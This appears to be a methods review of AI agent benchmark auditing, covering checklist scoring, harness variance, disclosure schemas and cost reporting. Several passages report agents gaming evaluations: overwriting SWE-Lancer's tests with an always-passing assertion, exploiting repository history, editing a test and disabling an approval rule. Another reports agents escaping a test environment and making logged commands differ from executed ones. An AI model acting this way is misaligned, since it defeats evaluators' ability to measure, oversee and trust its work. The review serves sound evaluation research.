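For R.9, the BIRD example adjusts every score on the leaderboard for wrong reference queries. Let *e* be the share of wrong reference queries and *p*₀ the agent's measured success rate. The formula treats a share *e* of the passes as false passes and the same share of the failures as false failures. The corrected rate is then

μ = (1 − *e*)*p*₀ + *e*(1 − *p*₀) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*₀

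With *e* = 0.1165, the leading system drops from 74.9% to 69.1%. Its 95% confidence interval, 66.8% to 71.4%, overlaps with those of the next 12 systems, so the rewritten leaderboard lists its possible rank as 1 to 13. Possible ranks are a good addition because people tend to assume that a system higher on a leaderboard is better.

The correction is doubtful. The interval excludes the published score of 74.9%, so readers can't treat it as an ordinary margin of error. The formula also pulls every score towards 50%. The weakest system, T5-Base, scored 6.3% but gets an interval of 14.6% to 18.4%. That would make sense only if T5-Base had answered correctly on nearly every task where it was marked as failing and the reference was wrong. A model that weak probably got most of those tasks wrong.

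Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Suppose a wrong reference query makes the grader reject correct answers but never accept wrong ones. The leading system's true rate would then be about 74.9% / (1 − 0.1165), or 85%, which is higher than its measured score instead of lower. Correcting the reference queries and grading the agents again would be safer. Other developers can usefully copy the example's structure, but I wouldn't copy the formula.

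### Scoring SWE-Lancer

Each part's score is the share of applicable items that the benchmark satisfies. For SWE-Lancer, the published score sheet comes to this:

| Part | Passed | Failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Task validity | T.1–4, T.6–9 | T.5, T.10 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Outcome validity | O.d.1, O.f.1 | O.d.2, O.f.2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Reporting | R.1–3, R.5–8 | R.4, R.9–13 | 7/13 = 0.54 |

Experts had verified SWE-Lancer's tests, which simulate a user's entire workflow. SWE-Lancer lost credit on O.d.2 because its developers didn't measure the quality of the tests with an objective metric. It also lost credit on O.f.2 because the tests have fixed time limits, so a slow machine can change the result.

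SWE-Lancer gets 0.8 for task validity despite a flaw that could let an agent score 100% without solving any task. The two failed task-validity items both describe this flaw. Agents run Python scripts with access to the file system, which also contains the tests. The tests are in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent can list the archive's contents and overwrite its files without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with `assert 1 == 1`, which always passes.

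Even SWE-Lancer's 0.8 is generous. T.2 and T.3 concern external services, and it gets both points because it doesn't use any. If Zhu and colleagues had dropped these items as inapplicable, as they do with outcome items, the score would be 6 out of 8, or 0.75. Cybench similarly gets R.8, R.9 and R.11 because the assessors found no flaws for its developers to discuss.

Assessors also have to decide how many checklist items a flaw violates. KernelBench runs the reference program in the same process as the agent's code, so that code may be able to read the correct results from memory. Zhu and colleagues failed KernelBench on T.5 for this but passed it on T.10, whereas they failed SWE-Lancer on both items for letting agents access its tests.

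### Equal weights or pass and fail

The overall score on the project's website is the mean of the three parts. Zhu and colleagues give SWE-Lancer 61.3 and SWE-bench Verified 60.3. SWE-Lancer scores higher only because its developers reported more. SWE-bench Verified would lead by 75 to 65 on the two validity parts alone.

Items have different weights in this overall score because the three parts have different numbers of items. For SWE-Lancer, one outcome item is worth 8.3 points, one task item 3.3 and one reporting item 2.6. Its developers could gain 8.3 points by fixing the time limits in their tests, but only 6.7 by stopping agents from overwriting the tests.

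Equal weights within each part are still defensible because anyone can recompute the score and nobody can adjust the weights to favour a particular benchmark. Unequal weights also need a justification. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, gives its most important criteria a weight of 12, so that failing one outweighs failing up to five "merely important" ones. It acknowledges that its constants "were set by judgment". Two careful people could choose different constants for the ABC and get different rankings.

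Weights based on data avoid that problem but create another. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of work on computing infrastructure, gives each check a weight of (1 − *p*) + 0.1, where *p* is the share of attempts that pass it. An agent that passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest gets about 0.53, instead of the 0.875 it would get with equal weights. This works well for distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. In the ABC, however, it would give the most weight to the items that the fewest benchmarks meet, even if other items matter more. Only one of the ten benchmarks reported results for a trivial agent (R.13), while eight isolated the agent from the answers (T.5), so R.13 would get a weight of 1.0 and T.5 only 0.3.

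*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, uses mandatory requirements instead. In its simpler formula, the score is

*r* = *G* × (sum of the weights of passed criteria) / (sum of all weights)

where *G* is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any. With T.5 and T.10 as the mandatory items, SWE-Lancer's task-validity score would fall from 0.8 to zero.

This suits validity better than an average does, because clear documentation of tool versions doesn't make a score more meaningful if agents can overwrite the tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) adds that developers can't excuse a shortcut because current agents don't take it. Some agents in the study solved tasks properly even though a shortcut was available, but another agent, or the same one on another run, might take it. The paper also recommends a new audit whenever the environment,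 grader, harness or scoring rule changes, so a pass on these items shouldn't be permanent.

However, a strict rule would magnify inconsistencies in the existing score sheets. The assessors counted the tasks an idle agent passes against WebArena under T.10, but against τ-bench only under outcome validity. WebArena's task-validity score would therefore drop to zero, while τ-bench would keep full marks.

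Pass-or-fail scoring makes sense for T.5, T.10 and the outcome items that trivial agents exploit, but only if developers also report how much of the score an agent can get without doing the work. That figure is 100% for SWE-Lancer, about 40% for τ-bench's airline tasks and at least 4.4% for WebArena. These figures are far more informative than a column of zeros, and developers could use them to decide which benchmark to repair first.

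### What the ABC leaves out

Developers could satisfy every applicable item and still publish a leaderboard that nobody can reproduce. The ABC has no item on the cost of running the model, the harness version, the model's temperature or reasoning effort, or the date of the run.

Checklist item T.1 covers the versions of tools but not of the harness around the model. T.6 requires a stable setup but not a container digest, which is a hash that identifies an exact build of the software environment. Without a digest, two evaluators can't easily confirm that they used the same build. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that scores are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the operating-system image, application versions and harness packages.

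A paper can describe its benchmark well and still leave these gaps. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the paper on AgentBench, a benchmark with eight environments, full marks for identifying its tasks and scoring method. They gave it zero for cost, and half marks for the harness because it reports the prompts and turn limits but no container digest.

Tambi and colleagues report several of these details alongside their ABC answers. They name each agent by model and harness, fix the harness version, state that reasoning effort was high for all ten agents, and give the model cost per attempt, from $0.24 to $3.55. Such details don't fit easily into a form that developers complete when they release a benchmark, because the developers can't know which harness someone else will use a year later or what that run will cost. Whoever publishes the later score has to report these details.

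## Describing the harness, the environment and the model settings

A long checklist is worth filling in only if the run details it covers affect the score. The usual evidence that they do is that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, results that Zhang and colleagues cite. Only the lower figure is easy to trace to its source.

### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.5

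The 45.9% comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark developer's own leaderboard, and dates from January 2026 at the latest. It was measured with the SWE-agent harness on the 731 public tasks and has a margin of error of 3.6 points. Other models on the leaderboard ran in mini-swe-agent, and some had 50 turns per task while others had 250, so the set-ups described as "standardised" differ. Scale Labs doesn't give harness versions.

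Zhang and colleagues took the 55.4% from a page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. Quesma (2026) also lists the figure in a chart dated 6 April and marks it as self-reported. The chart doesn't state the Claude Code version, the turn limit or who ran the tasks.

Two other groups tested the same model on the public tasks. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, reports runs by Augment Code, which sells the agent Auggie. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports runs in Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line.

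| Source | Harness | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---:|
| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.9% |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.8% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.2% |
| CAIS | Terminus-2 | 51.4% |
| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.8% |
| Quesma | Claude Code | 55.4% |

The two scores for Claude Code are almost 6 points apart. Augment Code has a commercial interest in a low score for a competitor, but CAIS's result also casts doubt on the 9.5-point gap as a measure of Claude Code's quality, since a bare command line closed more than half of it. Claude Code's advantage over SWE-agent could be anywhere from about 4 to 9.5 points, and chance could explain much of a 4-point difference. Narrowing that range requires a description of the run behind the 55.4%.

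Access to the answers may have differed too. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked GitHub to keep agents from finding the human fixes. Morph relays a bug report in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited the history on 21% of 100 tasks. CAIS says SWE-agent exposes the full history, but Morph says it hides the relevant folder.

Knowing which harness was used isn't enough to determine the score either. CAIS measured 54.7% for GPT-5.4 and 50.7% for its mini version in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7% and 54.4%.

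The larger gaps that Zhang and colleagues collected also need careful interpretation. Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in its developer's own harness. On a small version of that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% in SWE-agent to 34% in a general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. These drops show that a general harness can be a poor choice for code repair, but they are weak evidence about the choice between two good coding harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a sixfold difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Mobile, with 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That run had 50 tasks, so the agent solved one in the first harness and six in the second.

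### Comparisons that change only the harness

Experiments in which one team changes only the harness provide better evidence. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, lists what stays fixed: the tasks, environments, model checkpoint, software that serves the model, context window, deadline and random seeds. Prompts, tool formats and retry rules may differ because they are part of the harness.

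Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three harnesses they built. The minimal harness passed the model its whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full harness also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. Each model ran twice in each harness. The models scored 8.5 to 13 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one, while the best and worst models within any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

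To compare the two effects, they write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* in harness *H* and compute two variances:

HV(*M*) = Var over harnesses of *B*(*M*, *H*)

MV(*H*) = Var over models of *B*(*M*, *H*)

The average HV was 18.48 and the average MV was 2.37, so harness variance was 7.8 times as large. This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were compared. Zhang and colleagues selected models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ, and they don't claim that the ratio holds in general. They also count six reversals out of a possible nine in the ranking of two models, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one attempt out of 200.

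Logs from the two harnesses are useful for deciding what to report. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. The checks in the full harness caught failed edits and patches that broke other tests. A reader given only the harness's name and step limit would not learn about these failures or checks.

Several larger comparisons followed in late 2026. At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four models with four existing harnesses. These are the average percentages of tasks solved on 45 SWE-bench tasks, with four attempts at each:

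| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Changing the harness barely affects DeepSeek's score but changes Kimi's more than fourfold. DeepSeek beats MiniMax in Codex CLI but trails it by 30 points in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts, all four models scored best in Codex CLI, so it isn't simply a bad harness for Kimi.

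Other studies also found that the best harness depends on the model and the task. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench it did best in OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's own Codex. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, compared ten models in five harnesses under two configurations. For a given model and configuration, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4.

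Some of that gap is chance, because the best and worst of five scores would differ even if all five came from the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should compare a change of harness with a rerun in which nothing changes. It still found real harness effects for particular pairings, though their direction varied with the model.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) is a counterexample. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in OpenCode. The ranking of the models did not change with the harness. Their best score out of three attempts varied by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the average of three attempts varied somewhat more for Kimi. Perhaps mature harnesses produce similar results on some kinds of work. The study gives exact version numbers for the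 harnesses, so other researchers can check whether the result holds after an update.

A harness can also do so much of a task that scores barely depend on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those steps to the model and graded the records against the correct ones. Eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had to change the grader as well as the harness because the original grader gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

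They conclude that authors should report how much of the task the harness performs. If the harness makes decisions that the benchmark claims to test, developers can either return those decisions to the model or present the score as a result for the whole system.

### What counts as disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's schema of May 2026 turns these concerns into five fields that an auditor can check: benchmark identity, harness specification, inference settings, cost and a breakdown of failures. An auditor scores each field 1 if it is disclosed, 0.5 if it is partly disclosed and 0 if it is absent. The overall score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply.

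Authors state the benchmark's name and version, the tasks they ran and the grader's version. For the harness, they state its name and version, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the tools, the stopping rule and the software environment. For inference, they report the model, the engine that runs it, the sampling settings, the random seed and the run date. They also say how they combined attempts, because an agent scored on the best of several attempts can match another agent's single-attempt score while using ten times as many tokens.

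Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote a codebook to separate full from partial disclosure. Its main rules for the first three fields are:

| Item | Disclosed | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | A release tag, version string or commit | The benchmark's name alone |
| Tasks | A number, or "full set" | "The test set" |
| Environment | A container digest | A repository tag |
| Sampling | The method and the number of attempts per task | "Greedy decoding" alone |

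The rule on task counts is aimed at authors who run only part of a benchmark without saying so, which they may do because a full run can cost thousands of dollars per model. Giving only the benchmark's name can also mislead readers, because one name can cover different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks and 276 private ones, and Morph reports that Scale released a second version with 642 public tasks in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the original public set and 23.4% on the private one.

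The environment rule calls for a digest because the owner of a tag such as `latest` can attach it to another software image at any time. Build instructions don't solve this, since two people who run the build command published by MLE-bench can end up with different images. Moghadasi and Ghaderi debated whether a movable tag deserves any credit and settled on half, because a paper that gives one has at least described how to build the environment. A prose description with nothing to build from gets zero.

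The harness version also affects whether scores can be compared. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, so its scores from January and March of that year are not directly comparable.

The run date matters most for hosted models, which providers can replace without changing the name. For models that researchers run themselves, the inference engine matters more. Engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp differ in how they process batches and detect the end of a reply, and a small difference early in a task can change the agent's later actions.

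### How the schema got shorter

Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted an auditor to be able to score a paper in about an hour from its text and public repository, without running a model. They intended full marks to mean that a competent reader could attempt a faithful rerun. They began with a longer list of fields and cut or merged some as they scored their first papers. One field recorded whether a paper used the benchmark's reference harness. They merged it into the field for the harness's name and version because they often couldn't tell a reference harness from one that the paper's authors were proposing.

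They started without a codebook and needed one by the fourth paper. They chose not to weight the fields, to avoid an argument about which matters most, and they recommend publishing the five separate scores next to the average.

Some scoring boundaries remain unclear, especially for inference settings. The codebook requires only the sampling method and the number of attempts. The original SWE-bench paper gives both but got half marks because it doesn't name the inference engine for its open model. The AgentBench paper also leaves out the engine but got full marks, although one of the two researchers had argued for half. A more serious problem is that a paper on a hosted model can get full marks without a run date, even though the date was requested because hosted models can change without notice. A stricter rule would require the run date for every hosted model and the engine version for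 every other model.

### One run manifest, field by field

The same five groups make up the run manifest, which also records the final score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template describes a run of SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified:

| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Identity | SWE-bench Verified, version 1, with its commit; full set of 500 tasks; grader commit; no partial credit |
| Harness | SWE-agent 1.0.0; hash of the system prompt; tools `bash`, `edit` and `submit`; at most 50 steps; container digest |
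| Inference | Model name; Anthropic's programming interface; greedy sampling at temperature 0; at most 4,096 output tokens; no seed; one attempt per task; 1 May 2026 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and dollars, with the source of the prices |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type |
| Result | Share of tasks resolved |

If another team runs what it believes is the same agent and scores eight points lower, the two teams can first compare the benchmark and grader commits. If these match, both runs used the same tasks and tests. Matching container digests rule out a different software build, and matching prompt hashes rule out a different system prompt. If one run was in May and the other in October, the provider may have changed the model in between, and the teams can check whether it announced a change.

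If every entry matches, the gap may still be due to chance or to something the template doesn't cover. The template has no entry for the model's reasoning effort, how the harness shortens a long history, or what the harness does after an error. It also omits memory limits and internet access, which a container digest doesn't specify and which mattered in the tests by Anthropic and Cursor.

The limit of 4,096 output tokens is also ambiguous. It presumably applies to each reply, whereas the codebook covers the limit for a whole task. A team using the template should state the two limits separately.

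### Two more detailed descriptions of the harness

Zhang and colleagues' disclosure standard, also from May 2026, covers much of what the manifest leaves out. Their Harness Card has seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under context, for example, authors state how much text the model can receive and how the harness selects or summarises older steps. Scheduling covers retries and stopping, and governance covers permissions and human approval.

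The card for their full harness shows how specific the answers can be. According to the card, the harness has a context limit of 32,000 tokens, summarizes old steps and retrieves the five most relevant ones. It tries a failed call up to three times and can go back three checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues still needed a longer table, with 25 rows, to describe the three harnesses well enough for someone to repeat the experiment, including details such as whether the harness accepts an empty patch.

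Besides the card, they ask researchers either to test every model in the same harness or to vary both model and harness in a grid with at least two of each. Researchers who use a grid should also report how often the ranking of two models reverses when the harness changes.

Gertler and colleagues' portable specification of October 2026 is for describing a product as well as an evaluation. It divides the harness into eight components:

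- orchestration and planning
- context and memory
- tools and actions
- operational knowledge, meaning persistent instructions and procedures
- sandboxing
- permissions
- verification and observability
- runtime management, such as checkpoints and time limits

A component was kept only if it recurs across systems, can fail separately from the others and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. This is why sandboxing and permissions are separate components. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still delete files it had no permission to delete, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

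The main addition by Gertler and colleagues is a record of change. They ask authors to describe the released harness and state which parts may change. For each run, authors then record the starting configuration, every material change and the final configuration. A change is material if it alters one of the eight components, the model or the ability to undo changes. Authors also record who requested and who authorised each change, and how long it lasted. Gertler and colleagues fill in an example from Claude Code's documentation and find that the product doesn't produce any of the three run records in the form they want, although its logs would allow a partial reconstruction of the changes.

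None of the three forms contains everything in the other two:

| Information | Run manifest | Harness Card | Portable specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and task count | Yes | No | No |
| Harness name and version | Yes | No | Yes |
| System prompt or other instructions | Text or hash | No | Sources and loading order |
| Software environment | Container digest | Type of runtime and sandbox | Sandbox mechanism and version |
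| Context handling and retries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internet access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory and processor limits | No | No | Yes |
| Sampling settings and run date | Yes | No | No |
| Changes during the run | No | No | Yes |

The forms differ because each team has a different idea of what is enough information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi want readers to be able to identify a run and attempt to repeat it, so they care about exact versions and accept a hash in place of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues want readers to see which part of a harness could explain a difference in scores. Their card describes mechanisms in detail but doesn't ask for a digest, and the card for their own full harness would earn only partial credit under Moghadasi and Ghaderi's environment rule. Gertler and colleagues want to compare what different products can do and are allowed to do. They prefer a small mandatory core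 with optional extensions for each field of work, because a complete list of settings would differ for every product and make comparison harder.

The manifest is the best starting point for reporting a benchmark score, because a detailed account of context handling is of little use to readers who don't know which tasks the agent attempted. Authors should add the card's entries on context, retries and internet access, along with memory limits and reasoning effort. The change record is mainly worth keeping when an agent can edit its own tools or instructions.

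Papers should also describe the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark, which none of the three forms lists explicitly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Readers could easily mistake a difference like that for a difference between harnesses.

### Fixed harnesses, trade secrets and missing seeds

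Some researchers would rather standardise the harness than describe many different ones. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but point out that any fixed harness suits some models better than others. In CAIS's results with Terminus-2, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%. In the developers' own reports, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. Both rankings may be correct for the harnesses used. A standard harness makes clear what a leaderboard measures, but its operator still has to publish the version and settings.

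Others object that separating models from harnesses is artificial because they are sold together. This is a good reason to report a Claude Code score as a score for the whole product, but it doesn't justify using that score to rank the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between choosing a product and comparing models.

Companies may also regard their harness as a trade secret. Gertler and colleagues reply that a public record needn't contain source code or private prompts. A company could publish hashes of these and keep the originals for authorised auditors. They compare this to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that its supply chain is easier to audit without revealing everything about it. But outsiders can use a hash only to check whether two runs used the same prompt, not whether the prompt contained hints about the benchmark.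 Gertler and colleagues think leaderboards and large customers are best placed to demand more disclosure, because they can refuse products that come without a record.

Authors often can't set a random seed for a hosted model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept an explicit statement that no seed was available, so authors don't lose credit for something they can't control. They also ask for the run date, which readers can compare with the provider's announcements. If the provider announces nothing, readers can't tell which model answered, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that nobody outside the company can solve this. Even a seed wouldn't identify the model or the engine, but repeated runs at least show how much the score varies.

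Harnesses that change during a run are harder to describe. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then switches off the approval rule for that tool. Each change might look harmless on its own. A description from the start of the run would be out of date by the end, and one from the end wouldn't show the sequence of changes.

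Their change record addresses this only if the agent can't tamper with it. An agent that can switch off an approval rule might also be able to leave that fact out of the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log to be append-only and stored where the agent can't write. Even a log protected this way may contain false entries. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an independent investigation found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they executed. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained such passages, all small in scale. Auditors therefore also need an independent observation of what the agent executed.

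## Reporting what the evaluation cost

Few papers report the cost entries in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's run manifest. Readers need them to interpret a score, because an evaluator can often raise the score by spending more, without improving the agent.

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving any given programming problem, and each problem comes with a few example tests. An evaluator could put the model in a loop that runs the tests and asks again after every failure. If the tries are independent and the tests are reliable, the chance of solving a problem within *k* tries is

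1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *p* is the chance on a single try. With *p* = 0.5 and three tries, the score rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the average bill rises by 75%. Real tries aren't independent, so the gain is usually smaller, but it can continue for a very long time. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and to over 30% with a million.

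### Three published agents against a retry loop

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether published agents did better than such a loop. They re-ran three agents with public code (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. All three run the model's code on example tests. When a test fails, LDB debugs the code, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before trying again.

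The researchers compared them with three baselines that need almost no design:

- Retry asks GPT-4 for a solution up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 0 to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

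They ran every agent five times. The table gives the average accuracy and the average cost of all 164 problems.

| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

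The warming baseline matched the best published agent at well under half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. None of the three agent papers reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that compared its agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. Readers could therefore easily credit planning or reflection with gains that a simple loop would also have produced.

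The experiment shows that a paper proposing a new agent should compare it with a retry loop of similar cost, but not that elaborate agents are useless. HumanEval problems are short, and a retry loop works well on them because the agent can see example tests. On SWE-bench, the tests are hidden, so the agent has no equally easy way to know when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues also expect that debugging and reflection might help on harder tasks.

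### Scores that the re-runs did not reproduce

The same re-runs exposed problems with the published accuracies.

| Agent | Published | Average of five re-runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| LDB (starting from Reflexion's code, debugging with GPT-3.5) | 95.1% | 88.9% |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 alone, as reported in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% |

The last row matters most for the claim that agent design had improved results. In the published figures, LDB's best version beat plain GPT-4 by 20 points, but in the re-runs it trailed by less than one point. The newer GPT-4 used in the re-runs doesn't explain the difference, since the June 2023 version still scored 86.5% on its own. The LDB paper also stated that GPT-3.5 had written the starting code, but it was written by GPT-4.

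Other discrepancies came from the tasks and the grading. Reflexion dropped the three HumanEval problems that have no example tests. LATS dropped those three and one more, and checked some solutions against only part of the benchmark's tests, which added about three points to the score. On WebArena, the evaluation of the STeP agent left out eight tasks, and its logs count a task as solved although the site's posting limit had stopped the agent from finishing it.

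Kapoor and colleagues blame errors in agent evaluations mostly on missing standards instead of careless developers. HumanEval's creators designed it for models that answer once, so teams testing agents had to adapt it, and each did so differently. Cost made the errors harder to notice. SWE-agent's developers capped spending at $4 per task, so one pass over the more than 2,000 tasks in SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. At that price, few teams will repeat their own evaluations, and even fewer will repeat another team's.

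### Plotting accuracy against cost

Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost and marking the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both. LATS is far from the frontier because the warming baseline is both cheaper and more accurate.

They draw the frontier as a convex curve because a user can always mix two agents. For example, a user who sent a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would pay about $1.93, about the same as for plain GPT-4, but could expect an accuracy of about 91.2% instead of 89.6%.

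They also recommend reporting input and output token counts alongside the dollar figure, so that readers can recompute the cost if prices change. They built a web page where readers can enter current prices and see the plot update.

Kapoor and colleagues separate evaluation for model research from evaluation for buyers. A researcher may want to know whether a new training method improves a model, while a buyer wants to know which agent to use in a product and what it will cost. A benchmark that suits the researcher can mislead the buyer. In NovelQA, for example, a model reads a whole novel and answers all the questions about it in one go. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with a cheaper method that retrieves only a few relevant passages for each question. Both methods got about 68% right, and retrieval cost roughly half as much, $52.80 against $99.80. But readers usually ask one question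 at a time, so the benchmark understates how much more they would pay for the model to read the whole novel. For a single question about a new novel, retrieval costs about $0.05 and reading the whole novel costs about $1.12, or 22 times as much.

### What HAL found for $40,000

Much of the same team then built a leaderboard on these principles. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 rollouts for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), testing nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. HAL's software logs the tokens in every model call and converts them to dollars at the prices of 24 September 2025.

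The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, but this reflects its low price more than its ability. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, it solved 27% of tasks for $5, while GPT-5 solved 42% for $171 in the same harness. Both can be on the frontier, even though the cheaper model is unsuitable for a buyer who needs the higher success rate.

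Spending more on reasoning often didn't improve accuracy either. HAL compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. For the same model and task, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

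These results are compatible with the gains from retrying. In a retry loop, money goes to a new attempt after a test shows that the last one failed, while a long single attempt may be expensive just because the agent is stuck.

The harness affects cost as well as accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold cost difference between two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, with accuracies only two points apart. But that comparison also changes the model, from GPT-5 in SeeAct ($171) to Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use ($1,577). Claude Sonnet 4 costs $246 in SeeAct, so Browser-Use costs 6.4 times as much with the same model, and it scores three points higher. With GPT-5, Browser-Use costs about four times as much as SeeAct and scores ten points lower.

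Agents can also rank differently by dollars than by tokens. HAL tested Claude Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks. It was on the frontier for accuracy and dollars in only one of them, but on the frontier for accuracy and tokens in three. The model uses tokens fairly efficiently, but a million input tokens cost $15 at the time, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5.

HAL's budget also limited its evaluations. Most were run only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

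Reporting cost becomes more useful once a benchmark can no longer separate agents by accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

### AstaBench's frozen price list

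Prices change between evaluations, so an agent tested in March may look more expensive than one tested in October merely because its provider has since cut prices. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 2,400 scientific research problems, avoids this by applying one frozen price list to every submission. Its software computes the cost from the logged tokens. If the developers update the list, they recalculate every cost on the leaderboard.

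The calculation includes discounts for cached tokens, because many agents rely on caching and some providers apply the discount automatically. It excludes discounts for slower service, such as batch processing. This keeps the comparison fair, though the figure may differ from what an evaluator paid.

AstaBench also labels each submission by openness and tooling. For openness, there are four levels:

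- public code and public model weights
- public code with a closed model
- a closed agent that outsiders can query from their own programs
- a closed agent available only through a user interface

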